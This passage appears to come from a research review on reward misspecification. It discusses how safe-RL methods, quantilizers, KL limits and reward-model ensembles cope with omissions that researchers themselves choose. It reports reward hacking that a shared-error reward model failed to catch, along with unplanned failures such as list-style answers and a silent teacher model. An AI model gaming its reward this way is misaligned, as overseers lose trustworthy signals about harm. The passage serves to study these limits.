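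This is probably the best demonstration that the remedies can work together, but it covers only a limited kind of ignorance. Although SOOPER's model is uncertain about exactly how the car will move, its designers have already specified that hitting tires is bad. The safety proof also assumes that the true physics lies within the model's stated range of uncertainty and that the cautious policy is safe. If the car did harm that the cost measure left out, that harm wouldn't count against the budget or make SOOPER fall back on the cautious policy.

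### Who chooses the omission

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what the model would leave out. Milli and colleagues deleted features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept lava off the training maps. Carey gave quantilizers deliberately flawed proxies, and in the user study of robots that learn missing features, the researchers told people which features to teach. Researchers can measure the harm an omission does only if they know about the omission, so these experiments can't include a harm that nobody has thought of.

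This makes it hard to say how well either remedy would work against real unawareness. An experimenter who adds lava to a map also decides how different it looks from grass, and so how easily the robot can notice it. Softening also gets help it wouldn't have in practice, because Coste and colleagues, like Laidlaw and colleagues, used the true reward to choose the best penalty for each method in their main reinforcement learning comparison.

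A stand-in for the true reward can have omissions too. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. When they switched to a language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking. The larger reward model had missed some of the harm because it shared the errors it was supposed to detect.

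Some failures were unplanned, such as the chat assistant's habit of answering in lists and the teacher's silence in the Mixtral experiment. Both occurred despite a limit on KL divergence, and the lists also appeared despite an ensemble. People could see both problems by reading the outputs, but that wouldn't reveal a harm that leaves no trace there. A separate team could keep its changes secret from the developers, as in the Monopoly tests, but it would still have to think of those changes.
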